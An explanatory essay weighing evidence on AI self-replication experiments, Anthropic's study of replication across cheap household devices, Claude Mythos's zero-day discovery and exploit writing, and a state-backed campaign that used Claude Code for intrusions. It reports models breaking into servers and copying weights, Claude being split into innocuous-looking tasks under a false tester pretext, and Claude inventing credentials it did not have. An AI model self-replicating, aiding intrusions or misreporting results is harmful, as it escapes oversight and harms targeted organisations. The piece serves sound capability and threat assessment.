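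Only the Qwen models, made by Alibaba, copied their own weights. The developers of the Claude and GPT models keep the weights on company servers, so the researchers had these models copy Qwen3.5-122B, a 119-gigabyte file that was already on the attacking machine. The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 is therefore evidence that it can break into an easy target and install a large model there. To copy itself, it would first have to steal its own weights from Anthropic, which is the first of the four abilities in the institute's tree.

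The experiment shows that those models can copy themselves under these conditions. A copy that answers requests is clear evidence of success, the two models in the table produced 25 such copies, and the researchers published their code and logs for others to check. Comparisons between the models are less reliable. Air and colleagues describe Qwen3.6-27B as already matching GPT-5.4, but the two used different scaffolds and copied files of different sizes. The samples are also so small that either model's true success percentage could be anywhere from the low twenties to the high forties.

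### Where the runs failed

Qwen3.5-122B took full control of the target in 30 (64%) of the 47 runs in which it did not refuse. It was then supposed to start a second agent to do the copying, because one agent would have run out of working memory, but it managed this in only 15 runs. The second agent found the model files in 12 runs (26%) and copied them in 9 (19%), and all nine copies worked.

The biggest loss therefore came at the handover between two stages that the model could often do. Testing breaking in and copying separately, each from a prepared starting point, would have missed it. Air and colleagues say that the failures after the handover mostly came from full memory or transfers that timed out, not from limits of capability. That distinction seems doubtful for a claim about what an agent can do unaided, since such an agent has to manage its own memory. If they are right, though,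 better scaffolding might raise the 19% without any change to the model.

Other models failed at different stages. Qwen3.6-27B took control less often (58% of runs). It copied the files in all but one of those runs, but failed in 11 more when starting the copy. Claude Opus 4 took control in all 36 runs but copied the weights in only 8. Claude Opus 4.5 launched a copy in 26 of 37 runs, but only 6 of those copies ever answered a request.

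Agents can sometimes succeed without reaching every milestone. In a second application, they took full control in 107 runs but logged in during only 90, because the application's flaw let them skip the login. An analyst who assumed that logging in was necessary and used the 79% login rate as a ceiling on the rate of full control would have set the ceiling too low.

### Why steady progress can look sudden

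If a task has eight independent, equally hard steps and an agent succeeds at each with probability *s*, it completes the whole task with probability *s*⁸. The per-step success rate is therefore the eighth root of the overall rate, so overall rates of 6%, 16% and 81% correspond to per-step rates of about 70%, 80% and 97%.

As an agent's per-step success rate improves, the share of attempts it completes rises slowly at first and then steeply. An agent that succeeds at 50% of its steps completes 0.4% of its attempts, and one that succeeds at 60% completes 1.7%, a difference few testers would notice. At 90% per step the agent completes 43%, and at 97% it completes 78%. When the per-step rate is 70%, another percentage point adds about 0.7 points to the completion rate, but at 97% it adds more than six.

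This explains part of the jump from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, though not all of it. In this model the failure rate per step fell from 30% to 20% in the six months between the first two releases, and then to 3% in the next three. So progress on the parts also sped up, unless chance exaggerated it. (With 37 runs, the true rate for Claude Opus 4.5 could be anything from about 8% to 31%.)

The steps also differed in difficulty. Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly perfect on the first five, but once its copies had started up, they answered requests only 23% of the time, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 4.6. If the older model had matched the newer one on that last step alone, its overall rate would have been 60% instead of 16%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the increase.

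Tests are more informative when they record each step a model completes as well as the final result. GPT-5 never made a working copy, but it logged into the target in 45 of its 47 runs. A model that almost always completes the first half of a dangerous task is probably much closer to completing all of it than a model that can't find the target, even though both score zero for working copies.

### What 85 failures say about the next model

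GPT-5.1 failed in all 85 runs that it did not refuse. By the rule of three, its success rate in that set-up was below about 3.5%, with 95% confidence.

Four months later OpenAI released GPT-5.4, which succeeded in 12 of 36 runs. If its true success rate had been 3.5%, the chance of 12 or more successes would have been about two in a billion. The bound may well have been correct for GPT-5.1, but it did not apply to GPT-5.4.

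A forecaster in November 2025 could have done better by looking beyond the count of failures. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out that month, had reached 16%, so the task was within reach of current models. For a claim that OpenAI's next few releases would manage it at least sometimes, the 85 failures were mild evidence against, since they suggested that GPT-5.1 had a serious weakness somewhere, but the success of a competitor's model should have outweighed them. A prior of perhaps 50% would have been defensible, and 3.5% would not. (This would also be a different claim, about whether the next model can do the task at all and not about how often GPT-5.1 does it.)

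### From one copy to a spreading population

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another copy. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a machine in Canada, and it copied itself to the United States, then to Finland and then to India, exploiting a different flaw each time. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it after the third copy. If each jump succeeded 33% of the time, as in the model's first-jump tests, all three would succeed in about one of 28 attempts. The chain is good evidence that such a sequence can happen, but it doesn't establish how often one would. In more controlled tests with the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 9% for the second jump and 6% for the third.

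A population of copies dies out if each makes fewer than one new copy, on average, before somebody removes it. A 33% success rate could be enough to sustain the population because an agent can retry. At an hour per attempt, it would make about eight copies a day, as long as it had fresh machines to attack. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days before a company detects an intruder, although a 119-gigabyte transfer should be easier to notice than most intrusions.

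The supply of targets is therefore probably a tighter limit than the success rate. An agent outside the laboratory has to find servers that are reachable from the internet, badly defended and equipped with suitable GPUs. Air and colleagues think this is likely the main bottleneck, but they did not test it. A survey of how many such servers exist would be more useful for estimating the chance of a self-copying agent at large than an improvement in Claude's score from 81% to 90%.

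An agent also needs a reason to copy itself, which in these experiments came from the prompt. Air and colleagues cite figures from the AI Security Institute, which saw measured replication ability rise from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025 but recorded no spontaneous attempts. This offers some reassurance about agents acting on their own initiative, but a criminal could still prompt an agent to replicate.

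*Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) describes a more recent test, a prototype virus built by researchers at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and ServiceNow. The virus runs AI models on the GPUs of the computers it infects and uses them to work out how to infect more. The researchers say such threats are "no longer theoretical", which is a claim about plausibility. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which published its own study two months later.

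### Anthropic's study of cheap devices

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published "AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter". The paper examined whether an AI system could get around the shortage of GPU servers by running on poorly secured household devices, such as TV streaming boxes. A month earlier Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested that AI might hijack "the entire internet" within a year using a botnet, a network of compromised devices. Sceptics had answered that models are too big to move around and need too much computing power.

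The study divides replication into five stages, which the Czech report *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* on volny.centrum.cz lists as finding a target, gaining the right to run code on it, transferring the model, starting it, and repeating the process from there.

Small models did well on some of these. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters got an AI server running on eight of nine types of hardware. A simple change to the scaffold, which let the model pass notes from one generation to the next, raised its success rate at this stage from 45% to between 61% and 84%. Anthropic also ran a 26-billion-parameter Google model spread across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. Together they produced one token, a word or piece of a word, every two and a half seconds.

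But the small models could not complete the stages in sequence, even when they could ask a larger model for help, because they did not use that help effectively. The only open-weight model that completed the sequence was GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte. In five trials on a network of eight emulated Android devices, it reached all eight devices four times and seven devices once. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate, powerful server and installed a much smaller model from Meta on the devices.

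GLM-5.2 could run the whole operation but was far too big for the devices, and the models that might fit could not run it. No system in the study copied itself from one cheap device to another.

This seems to conflict with Palisade's result from May, in which a 27-billion-parameter model completed the whole sequence a third of the time, but the two teams set different tasks. Palisade's targets were servers with GPUs, where standard software for running models works well, and Palisade split the job between two agents. Whether small models can integrate the steps therefore seems to depend a good deal on the hardware and the scaffold, so each result should get less weight in a prior for the other's conditions.

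The entry step was again very easy. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that Anthropic had removed some security steps, and the emulated devices accepted commands without a password. This has a precedent in some cheap television boxes, which also accept commands without a password when they leave the factory. Criminals have used boxes of this kind to build a botnet called Kimwolf, which infected about two million devices. Many other devices are better protected.

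### The objections and the forecast

Speed is the strongest objection. Anthropic estimates that the 9-billion-parameter model would need 28 to 51 hours to set itself up at the speed the boxes allow, and the larger one 71 to 150 hours, while an ordinary worm needs seconds. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 agent-years. This is the total for all the copies, which work in parallel, so the calendar time could be far shorter. If each infected device could set up another every 28 hours without fail, reaching two million would take 21 doublings, or about 25 days. No small model is anywhere near that reliable, and a fleet that moved so many large files would be easy to detect.

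A botnet would also provide little computing power. Anthropic estimates that one the size of Kimwolf could run models about as well as 40 H100s, a type of data-centre GPU. Palisade's larger Qwen model ran on two H100s, so an agent that broke into 20 servers with two H100s each would gain about as much computing power as one that took over more than two million television boxes.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the study, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Anthropic sells access to closed models and was warning about open ones. That is a reason to want independent tests, but it doesn't make the measurements wrong. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried. He told Global News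 that a system spread over many devices might have no single place where it could be shut down (*Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*). In *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) wrote at the end of October that the threat is less novel than it seems.

Anthropic forecast that a model with about 30 billion parameters could reach the necessary capability by the end of 2026. It extrapolated from small models' past rate of improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It expected actual replicators on small devices to follow soon afterwards, but said it did not know what form they would take. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes Anthropic researchers' description of a slow "digital slime mold" and also gives the alternative of a powerful model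 that quickly breaches data centres.

The date is less certain than the trend behind it. Only one open-weight model, GLM-5.2, completed the test, so the minimum score needed to succeed could be well below its score. A small model might also reach the same general score and still lose track of a long task. And because a small change in reliability at each step greatly changes the chance of completing the whole task, a modest error in the trend could move the date by several months either way.

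Even so, the forecast that some model of this size will complete the simplified test around the end of 2026 seems reasonable, given that Palisade's 27-billion-parameter model had already done something comparable on better hardware. A model that runs on ordinary television boxes and copies itself between them is much less likely by then. It would have to fit in the one to four gigabytes of memory on each box, or coordinate several boxes at once, and keep working through days of set-up at every step.

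## Claude Mythos and the search for unknown software flaws

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that it considered too good at attacking software for a general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could repair important software before similar models became common. Anthropic said the model could find zero-days, which are flaws unknown to a program's maintainers, and write exploits, the code that turns a flaw into a working attack. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that it could do both in every major operating system and every major web browser when a user told it to.

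The claim that the model could find zero-days and reliably write exploits for them had two parts, with very different priors. AI systems were already finding zero-days. One company's system had found all 12 flaws that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed in a single release, and Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 validated flaws. It would have been surprising if a stronger model could not do the same. But Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. The prior that its successor would write exploits reliably was therefore much lower, though not tiny, since the two successes showed that the task was just within reach.

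### What Anthropic could show

Carlini and colleagues used a simple scaffold. They put a program and its source code in an isolated container and had the model rank the files by how likely each was to contain a flaw. They then started a separate agent on each promising file with a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability. The agents could read, run and debug the program. A final agent discarded reports that were wrong or trivial.

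One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It is in the code that tracks which parts of a transmission have arrived. OpenBSD compares two positions in the data by subtracting one from the other, which works as long as they are fairly close together. If an attacker names a position about two billion bytes away, the subtraction overflows, and the position seems to be both before a gap in the data and beyond everything received so far. OpenBSD then deletes its only record of a gap, tries to attach a new record to the deleted one, and crashes. Finding this flaw and several dozen lesser ones took about a thousand runs, which cost under $20,000 in total.

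The main example was a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing service of FreeBSD, another operating system. The service copies up to 400 bytes from a network message into a space with 96 bytes left, so as many as 304 bytes spill into neighbouring memory. With no human help after the initial request, Mythos found the flaw and wrote an exploit that gives anyone on the internet full control of the server. The attack needed more than 1,000 bytes but only 200 would fit in one message, so Mythos split it across six.

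Some critics doubted that Mythos deserved the credit. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* pointed out that FreeBSD's advisory named only "Claude", which could have meant Opus 4.6. Carlini has since confirmed that it was Mythos. An outside company got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, but only with a person guiding it, so Mythos's advantage here was mostly in putting the steps together without that guidance.

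The comparison on Firefox is the clearest measurement in the announcement. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in an earlier experiment, and when Anthropic repeated it with Mythos, the new model produced 181 working exploits. In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it could not exploit any of them from outside the machine. Anthropic said on the project's page that the model had made nearly all its discoveries, and written many exploits, "entirely autonomously, without any human steering". But researchers had worked with the model to extend its first exploit for one of the most alarming examples, a web page that lets an attacker write to the visitor's operating system kernel.

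Outsiders could check very little of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details and published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports. The fingerprints will later prove that Anthropic had those reports in April, but they won't show whether the reports are correct. Contractors had reviewed 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89% of them. That suggests the reports were mostly sound, although Anthropic paid the reviewers.

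### AISLE's reply

AISLE, the Prague start-up whose system had found the 12 OpenSSL flaws, replied within days. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, the company's founder, Stanislav Fort, described the work as a pipeline of scanning a large body of code for places worth examining, detecting flaws there, verifying that they are real and writing patches. An attacker also has to build an exploit. Fort argued that small, cheap models could already do the detection, and that the advantage came from the system around the model.

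To test this, he cut the flawed function out of FreeBSD, told eight models that its input came from the network, and asked them to assess it. All eight found the overflow, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. On the OpenBSD flaw, only OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b recovered the full chain of reasoning, while Kimi K2 recovered part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw's severity perfectly, classified the OpenBSD code as robust.

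Fort gave the models a good deal of help. He had already chosen the function for them to examine, which in the FreeBSD kernel meant picking it out of some 7.5 million lines of code. His OpenBSD prompt also suggested considering what happens when the numbers wrap around, which is central to the flaw. He acknowledges both points and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would do in an unaided scan.

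Fort also asked the models about exploiting the flaw, and they correctly explained which of FreeBSD's defences were missing and what kind of attack would work. When he told them that the attack code was too long to fit, none proposed splitting it across several messages. Some suggested other workarounds, which he found plausible but did not test. He accepts that Mythos may be different from these models at this step.

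AISLE sells a system that can use many companies' models, so it gains if people believe the system matters more than the model. Anthropic sells the model, and each company chose to measure the stage of the work where its own product looks best.

### From the function back to the file

A model that can spot a flaw in a single function may still miss it in a 1,600-line file. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested this by giving five models the whole file containing each flaw and asking them to find the vulnerability, eight times per model. No model gave a fully correct account in any of the 80 runs. In only three runs did a model name the right function as its main finding and explain part of what was wrong.

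The same models did far better when given only the function. Opus 4.6 had missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight runs on the whole file, but it identified at least two of the flaw's three elements in every run on the function. GPT-5.4 explained part of the FreeBSD flaw in two of eight runs on the whole file and in all eight on the function. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in picking out the function, which Fort had done for the models.

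Semgrep concluded that the models could not find these flaws without very revealing hints. Eight runs each are too few to support that conclusion, because they are compatible with a success rate of up to 31%. No one ran Mythos on Semgrep's test either, so its success rate per attempt on these two files is unknown.

A small change to the scaffold was enough to overturn part of the result. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the model first planned how to split the file into chunks, and a separate agent then examined each chunk. Opus 4.6 found both flaws in three runs out of three. GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw every time and the OpenBSD flaw never. Neither model fully reproduced two other published Mythos findings, in the video library FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL, and Vidoc did not attempt any exploits. (Vidoc and Semgrep both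 sell code-security tools, so both benefit from the view that models need such tools around them.)

Vidoc still started from the right file. Its scans cost up to $30 per file, and the FreeBSD kernel has about 35,000 files, so scanning all of them could cost around $1 million. Ranking the files first or using a cheaper scan would cut that considerably. But scanning more code produces more false alarms, which somebody has to check.

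### What an alarm is worth

A test that contains only flawed code can't measure false alarms. A program that answered "vulnerable" to everything would also have scored eight out of eight. After Fort published his results, Chase Brower, a reader on X, reported that one of the small models still flagged the repaired version of the FreeBSD function as flawed.

Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. All 18 runs on the flawed code raised an alarm, but so did 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. The likelihood ratio of an alarm was therefore low:

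(18/18) / (12/18) = 1.5

Suppose, for illustration, that one function in 1,000 has a serious flaw. An alarm would raise the prior odds of a flaw from 1:999 to 1.5:999, a probability of about 0.15%. Someone who checked every alarm would read an average of 667 reports for each real flaw.

GPT-OSS-120b made no mistakes on either version, but three correct answers on repaired code are too few to show that choosing this model solves the problem. They are compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 63%.

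In *System Over Model*, Fort changed the system instead. He built a scanner that writes a short briefing on each file, prompts a cheap model to look for flaws, and then puts every finding through several rounds of sceptical review. He ran it three times with each of six models, a slightly different set from the earlier six, on the whole FreeBSD file before and after the repair.

| Procedure | Alarms on flawed code | Alarms on repaired code | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an alarm is real | Alarms to check per real flaw |
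|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct question about the function | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 1.5 | 0.15% | 667 |
| Scanner with review rounds, whole file | 13 of 18 | 1 of 18 | 13 | 1.3% | 78 |

The scanner missed the flaw in five runs, but each of its alarms provided almost nine times as strong evidence of the flaw. The exact figure is very uncertain, because one false alarm in 18 runs is compatible with a rate of up to 27%, which would lower the scanner's ratio to about 3. The second row also counts only alarms about this one flaw, not other false alarms in the file. But a repaired function is an unusually hard test because it looks almost identical to the flawed one, so either procedure would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary functions.

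In an outside test, *System Over Model, Tested*, the security researcher clearbluejar ran Fort's scanner with Google's Gemma 4 31B on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the flaw that Mythos had found. Thirty findings survived the review rounds, but only one was a real defect, and it wasn't that flaw. The model did find the flaw in all 17 repeat scans of the right file, so the first miss was bad luck. An extra stage that checked whether an attacker could reach the suspicious code cut the 30 findings to 5. It also kept the flaw in all five trials where clearbluejar gave it that finding.

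Fort's team also ran the scanner over the entire FreeBSD kernel with GPT-5.4-nano, one of OpenAI's cheapest models. This scan, a scan of OpenBSD's kernel and all the benchmark runs cost under $100 in total. Hundreds of findings remained after review. The team used coding assistants to help examine the 30 to 40 highest-ranked findings, and several were real bugs. AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* reports that the maintainers have since confirmed and patched some of them, including a 26-year-old memory flaw.

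This is much better evidence for AISLE's position than the original eight-out-of-eight result, because nobody told the model where to look. A cheap model can search a whole kernel and find something new. But it could not separate its real findings from its false ones, so people and stronger tools had to do that.

### Exploits as a way of checking

A program that crashes when given a particular input has a flaw, regardless of how credible the original report seemed. Anthropic's agents could run the software with Address Sanitizer, which detects illegal uses of memory as they happen. Anthropic had earlier sent Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, 112 reports of flaws that Opus 4.6 had found and checked this way, and all were real. By the rule of three, the share of false reports was therefore below about 2.7%, with 95% confidence. To raise the probability of a claim from one in 1,000 to 97.3%, a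 check needs a likelihood ratio of about 36,000, compared with 1.5 for a small model's opinion.

A working exploit is an even more convincing check, because it also proves that the flaw matters. In Semgrep's *Mythos* (2026), the company's founder calls exploit writing the model's biggest advance for this reason. An agent that can write exploits can discard its own false alarms.

In Fort's pipeline, exploit construction is an optional last stage that defenders seldom need. That is reasonable for patching, since a maintainer can fix a flaw without exploiting it. But if exploits are also used to verify findings, a model that gets better at building them also gets better at verification, which is an earlier stage. Measuring the stages separately would miss this link and understate the model's overall capability.

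The check misses some real flaws. An agent that reports only what it can exploit will leave out flaws that are too hard for it to exploit. Many other flaws, such as a login page that admits the wrong person, never cause a crash. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their near-perfect test doesn't work for these.

### Tests of exploitation and of whole attacks

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of two academic benchmarks that measure exploit writing directly. Both appeared in the month after the announcement. One of them, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser, together with their patches. Mythos used 21 of the flaws to take full control of the V8 process. No other model did this with the same scaffold, and only one did it with a private scaffold, for two flaws.

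ExploitGym has 898 known flaws and allows two hours for each, with some security defences switched off. Mythos succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15. Anthropic ran its own models in both benchmarks, though ExploitBench's creators checked the transcripts and a program scored the results. Anthropic's role in running the tests is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on a longer sequence, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that runs from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. Mythos averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, which it did in three of its ten attempts.

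Three successes against none is weak evidence by itself, but the later results are stronger. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that in May a newer version finished the network in six of ten attempts and a second network, which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

AISI's networks had no defenders watching them, and AISI did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but AISI cannot say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Mythos was less exceptional at attacking networks than at writing exploits. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was on sale to the public, soon reached a similar level to the first version of Mythos.

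XBOW, a company that sells automated attack testing, compared Mythos and GPT-5.5 at finding flaws in websites. It found Mythos substantially better when both models had only source code to work from, but GPT-5.5 was considerably cheaper to run.

None of these tests covers Anthropic's whole claim that the model finds unknown flaws in real software and then exploits them. The benchmarks supply the flaw, and AISI ran its test on a network it had built itself. The best outside evidence on whether the model finds unknown flaws comes from people who maintain real programs.

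### Firefox and curl

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026 and attributed 271 of them to Mythos. According to the title of Mozilla's account, listed in gwern.net's *‘Claude Mythos AI’ directory*, the April total exceeded that of the previous 15 months combined. Maintainers had to accept and repair each bug, so this is strong evidence that Mythos finds many real flaws in a program that experts had searched for decades.

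It is weaker evidence of how much better Mythos is than other tools. If April's 423 fixes exceed the total for 15 months, those months averaged fewer than 29 fixes each. Without the 271 credited to Mythos, April still had 152, more than five times that average. Something besides Mythos must have contributed, perhaps other models or more people looking for flaws.

The result was very different for curl, a data-transfer program installed on billions of devices. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, reports a single vulnerability. According to Fort's *“Mythos” at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, the scan listed five "confirmed" issues, of which Stenberg's team judged three to be false alarms, one an ordinary bug and one a low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg called the hype around Mythos "primarily marketing".

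Mythos probably missed at least six flaws in curl. After the curl team had dealt with the Mythos report, AISLE scanned the code again and says it was credited with six further vulnerabilities. Curl may have had few flaws left, since its developers are careful and several AI tools had already checked the code, but that probably doesn't fully explain why Mythos found so few. A single scan is a small sample, and AISLE knew the code well after working on it for about a year. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Mythos is far better than every other system at finding flaws.

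Fort's other comparisons are weaker. He counts three publicly credited flaws each for AISLE and Anthropic in FreeBSD, and five for AISLE and one for Anthropic in an April 2026 OpenSSL release. These counts depend on how hard each company looked, which nobody outside the companies knows, and they leave out flaws still under embargo.

Mythos also did poorly in the most recent test, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (August 2026). The test covered flaws that let one user see another's records by changing an identifier in a request. Mythos found 20 of the 144 known cases (13.9%), which ranked 15th of 17, and 80% of its reports were correct. Claude Opus 5, a newer model, found 38.2%. The older Opus 4.7 found 23.5%, and 80% of its reports were also correct.

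Flaws of this kind don't make a program crash, so the model's skill at exploiting memory errors helps little. The comparison was also uneven, because Semgrep could run Mythos only inside an Anthropic product that looks for many types of flaw at once, and it scored the reports by a different method. In the same benchmark, the share of flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found varied by a factor of 6.5 between three scaffolds, which is larger than any gap between models. Mythos's low rank may therefore reflect the product more than the model.

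### More plausible and less singular

AISLE's first experiment should have made the claim that Mythos finds unknown flaws slightly more believable, though many people took it as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated. Eight models detected the flaw when given the FreeBSD function that contained it, which showed that one part of the job was easy. If all eight had failed, it would have been harder to believe that any model had found the flaw by itself in a whole kernel.

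The experiment did weaken the claim that only Mythos could do this. Fort's scan of the FreeBSD kernel, Vidoc's replications and the curl results have weakened it much further. The claim now looks wrong for finding flaws. It held up well for writing exploits in the spring of 2026, and Fort does not claim that AISLE matches Mythos there.

Each side answered the other's claims with evidence about a different capability. Critics cited evidence that flaws could be detected cheaply as if it cast doubt on the exploits. Anthropic's announcement presented finding flaws and exploiting them as a single advance, so the evidence of exploitation made the discovery seem exceptional too.

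Each claim matters to a different decision. A maintainer deciding whether to patch faster needs to know only that attackers can find old flaws cheaply, and by April that was close to certain with or without Mythos. Anthropic's decision to restrict the model makes sense only if others can't easily get the same ability elsewhere. That was a reasonable assumption for writing exploits but a poor one for finding flaws, and Anthropic did not expect it to hold for long. In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at the level of Mythos would be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

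## Two reports of AI-run cyberattacks and the evidence behind each

In mid-September 2025, about seven months before it announced Mythos, Anthropic noticed that somebody was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into real organisations. It published an account that November. The same month, the MIT Sloan School of Management withdrew a working paper that said AI drove about 80% of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock or steal a victim's files and demand payment.

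Both claims were plausible because hacking tools were freely available and language models had become able to operate them. But Anthropic had records of what its model did, while the paper's claim that AI was used was an inference from the names of criminal groups.

### The campaign in Anthropic's logs

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

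The attackers built a framework that split each attack into small tasks and handed them to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the attackers told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude mapped the target's network, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen credentials on other machines and sorted the data it found by intelligence value. A person chose the targets and gave approval before Claude exploited a flaw, used stolen credentials or took data out.

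In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, which took five to twenty minutes of the operator's time.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have credentials that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic's investigators couldn't take Claude's claims at face value either. A log in which Claude reports a successful break-in is weak evidence that one happened, and records from the victim's own database are much better evidence. Anthropic says it validated the successful intrusions but doesn't say how.

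### What the 80 to 90% measures

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It inferred this from the volume and speed of the requests. At the peak there were thousands, arriving at a rate of several per second. No person types that fast, so this is good evidence that software was sending them.

It is weaker evidence for the percentage, because calculating a share requires the total amount of work, and Anthropic can see only the work that passed through Claude. Suppose Claude did the equivalent of 90 hours of work and Anthropic estimates from the logs that people did 10. Claude's share would be 90%, but if people also spent 100 hours outside Claude building the framework and checking results, its share would be 45%.

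People did substantial work that the logs don't record. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part of the system. He also says that without the system, the campaign would have taken a team of about ten.

Anthropic's 90% figure is the share of the work that Claude did, not the share of attacks that succeeded. Claude could do nine-tenths of the work in an attack that failed, and most of these attacks did fail. Dan Tentler, a security researcher, treated the figure as a success rate when he asked why the models gave these attackers what they wanted "90% of the time" when everyone else gets flattery, refusals and nonsense, according to Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted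 attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). But it is reasonable to doubt, as he does, that attackers could get so much more out of the models than other people do, and the invented credentials and few successes suggest that they didn't.

CyberScoop's article also overstated the number of victims. It opens by saying that the group breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had said only that the group targeted about 30. If the "handful" of successful breaches means five, CyberScoop's figure is six times too high.

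### Old tools, a higher prior and a smaller advance

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the attackers' techniques were "all off-the-shelf" and that defenders could already detect them. Anthropic largely agrees, saying that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools and focused its own programming on integration rather than new capabilities.

The use of common scanners makes the attack easier to believe, although some readers took it as a reason to doubt the whole account. Attackers running such tools through a coding agent is roughly what people should have expected, whereas a campaign that depended on a new kind of exploit would have had a low prior. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, points out that many hacking tasks are similar enough to programming that Claude Code should be able to do them.

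There were also precedents. In March 2025, Klein's team had seen hackers copy and paste from chatbots. By June, it had found an attacker using Claude during intrusions, with people closely directing the work. Claude Opus 4, which was on sale by June, reliably broke into easy targets in Palisade's later self-copying tests.

Suppose someone thought, before reading Anthropic's report, that there was a 50% chance a state-backed group had run a largely automated campaign with a commercial model. Suppose also that Anthropic was 50 times more likely to publish such a report if this was true than if it was false. The report then raises the probability to 98%. If the attack had required something unprecedented, and the prior had been 0.1%, the same report would have raised the probability to only about 5%. Because the attack used ordinary tools, a report from one company can be nearly enough to establish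 that it happened.

The attackers' use of ordinary tools also makes the event less important, because its importance depends on how much more they could do with Claude than without it. Ars Technica notes that many researchers compare AI to Metasploit, an old hacking toolkit that proved useful without making attacks much more severe. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said that outsiders still don't know which tasks AI sped up and which standard tools could have handled.

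Klein's estimate of ten people is the best available answer, and it suggests that Claude reduced the labour needed more than the skill. That could still matter a lot, because a group that needs a tenth of the staff can attack more organisations, and unoriginal attacks can still work against unpatched servers. But the estimate is one person's judgement. Measuring the saving would require comparing similar teams attacking similar targets with and without Claude.

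### The missing indicators

Companies that report an intrusion usually publish indicators of compromise, such as the attackers' network addresses and fingerprints of their files, so others can check their own systems for the same attackers. Anthropic published none, and Beaumont said the report therefore gave defenders nothing to act on. The Stack quotes a security specialist known as djnn, who complained that very little of the report was verifiable.

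Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. Some outsiders could therefore check the account, but the public can't tell whether any did or what they found.

Publishing the indicators would have helped establish that the intrusions took place, since a victim could have searched its logs for the attackers' addresses. It would have done little to show how much of the work Claude did, because a network scan looks much the same to the victim whether a person or a model starts it.

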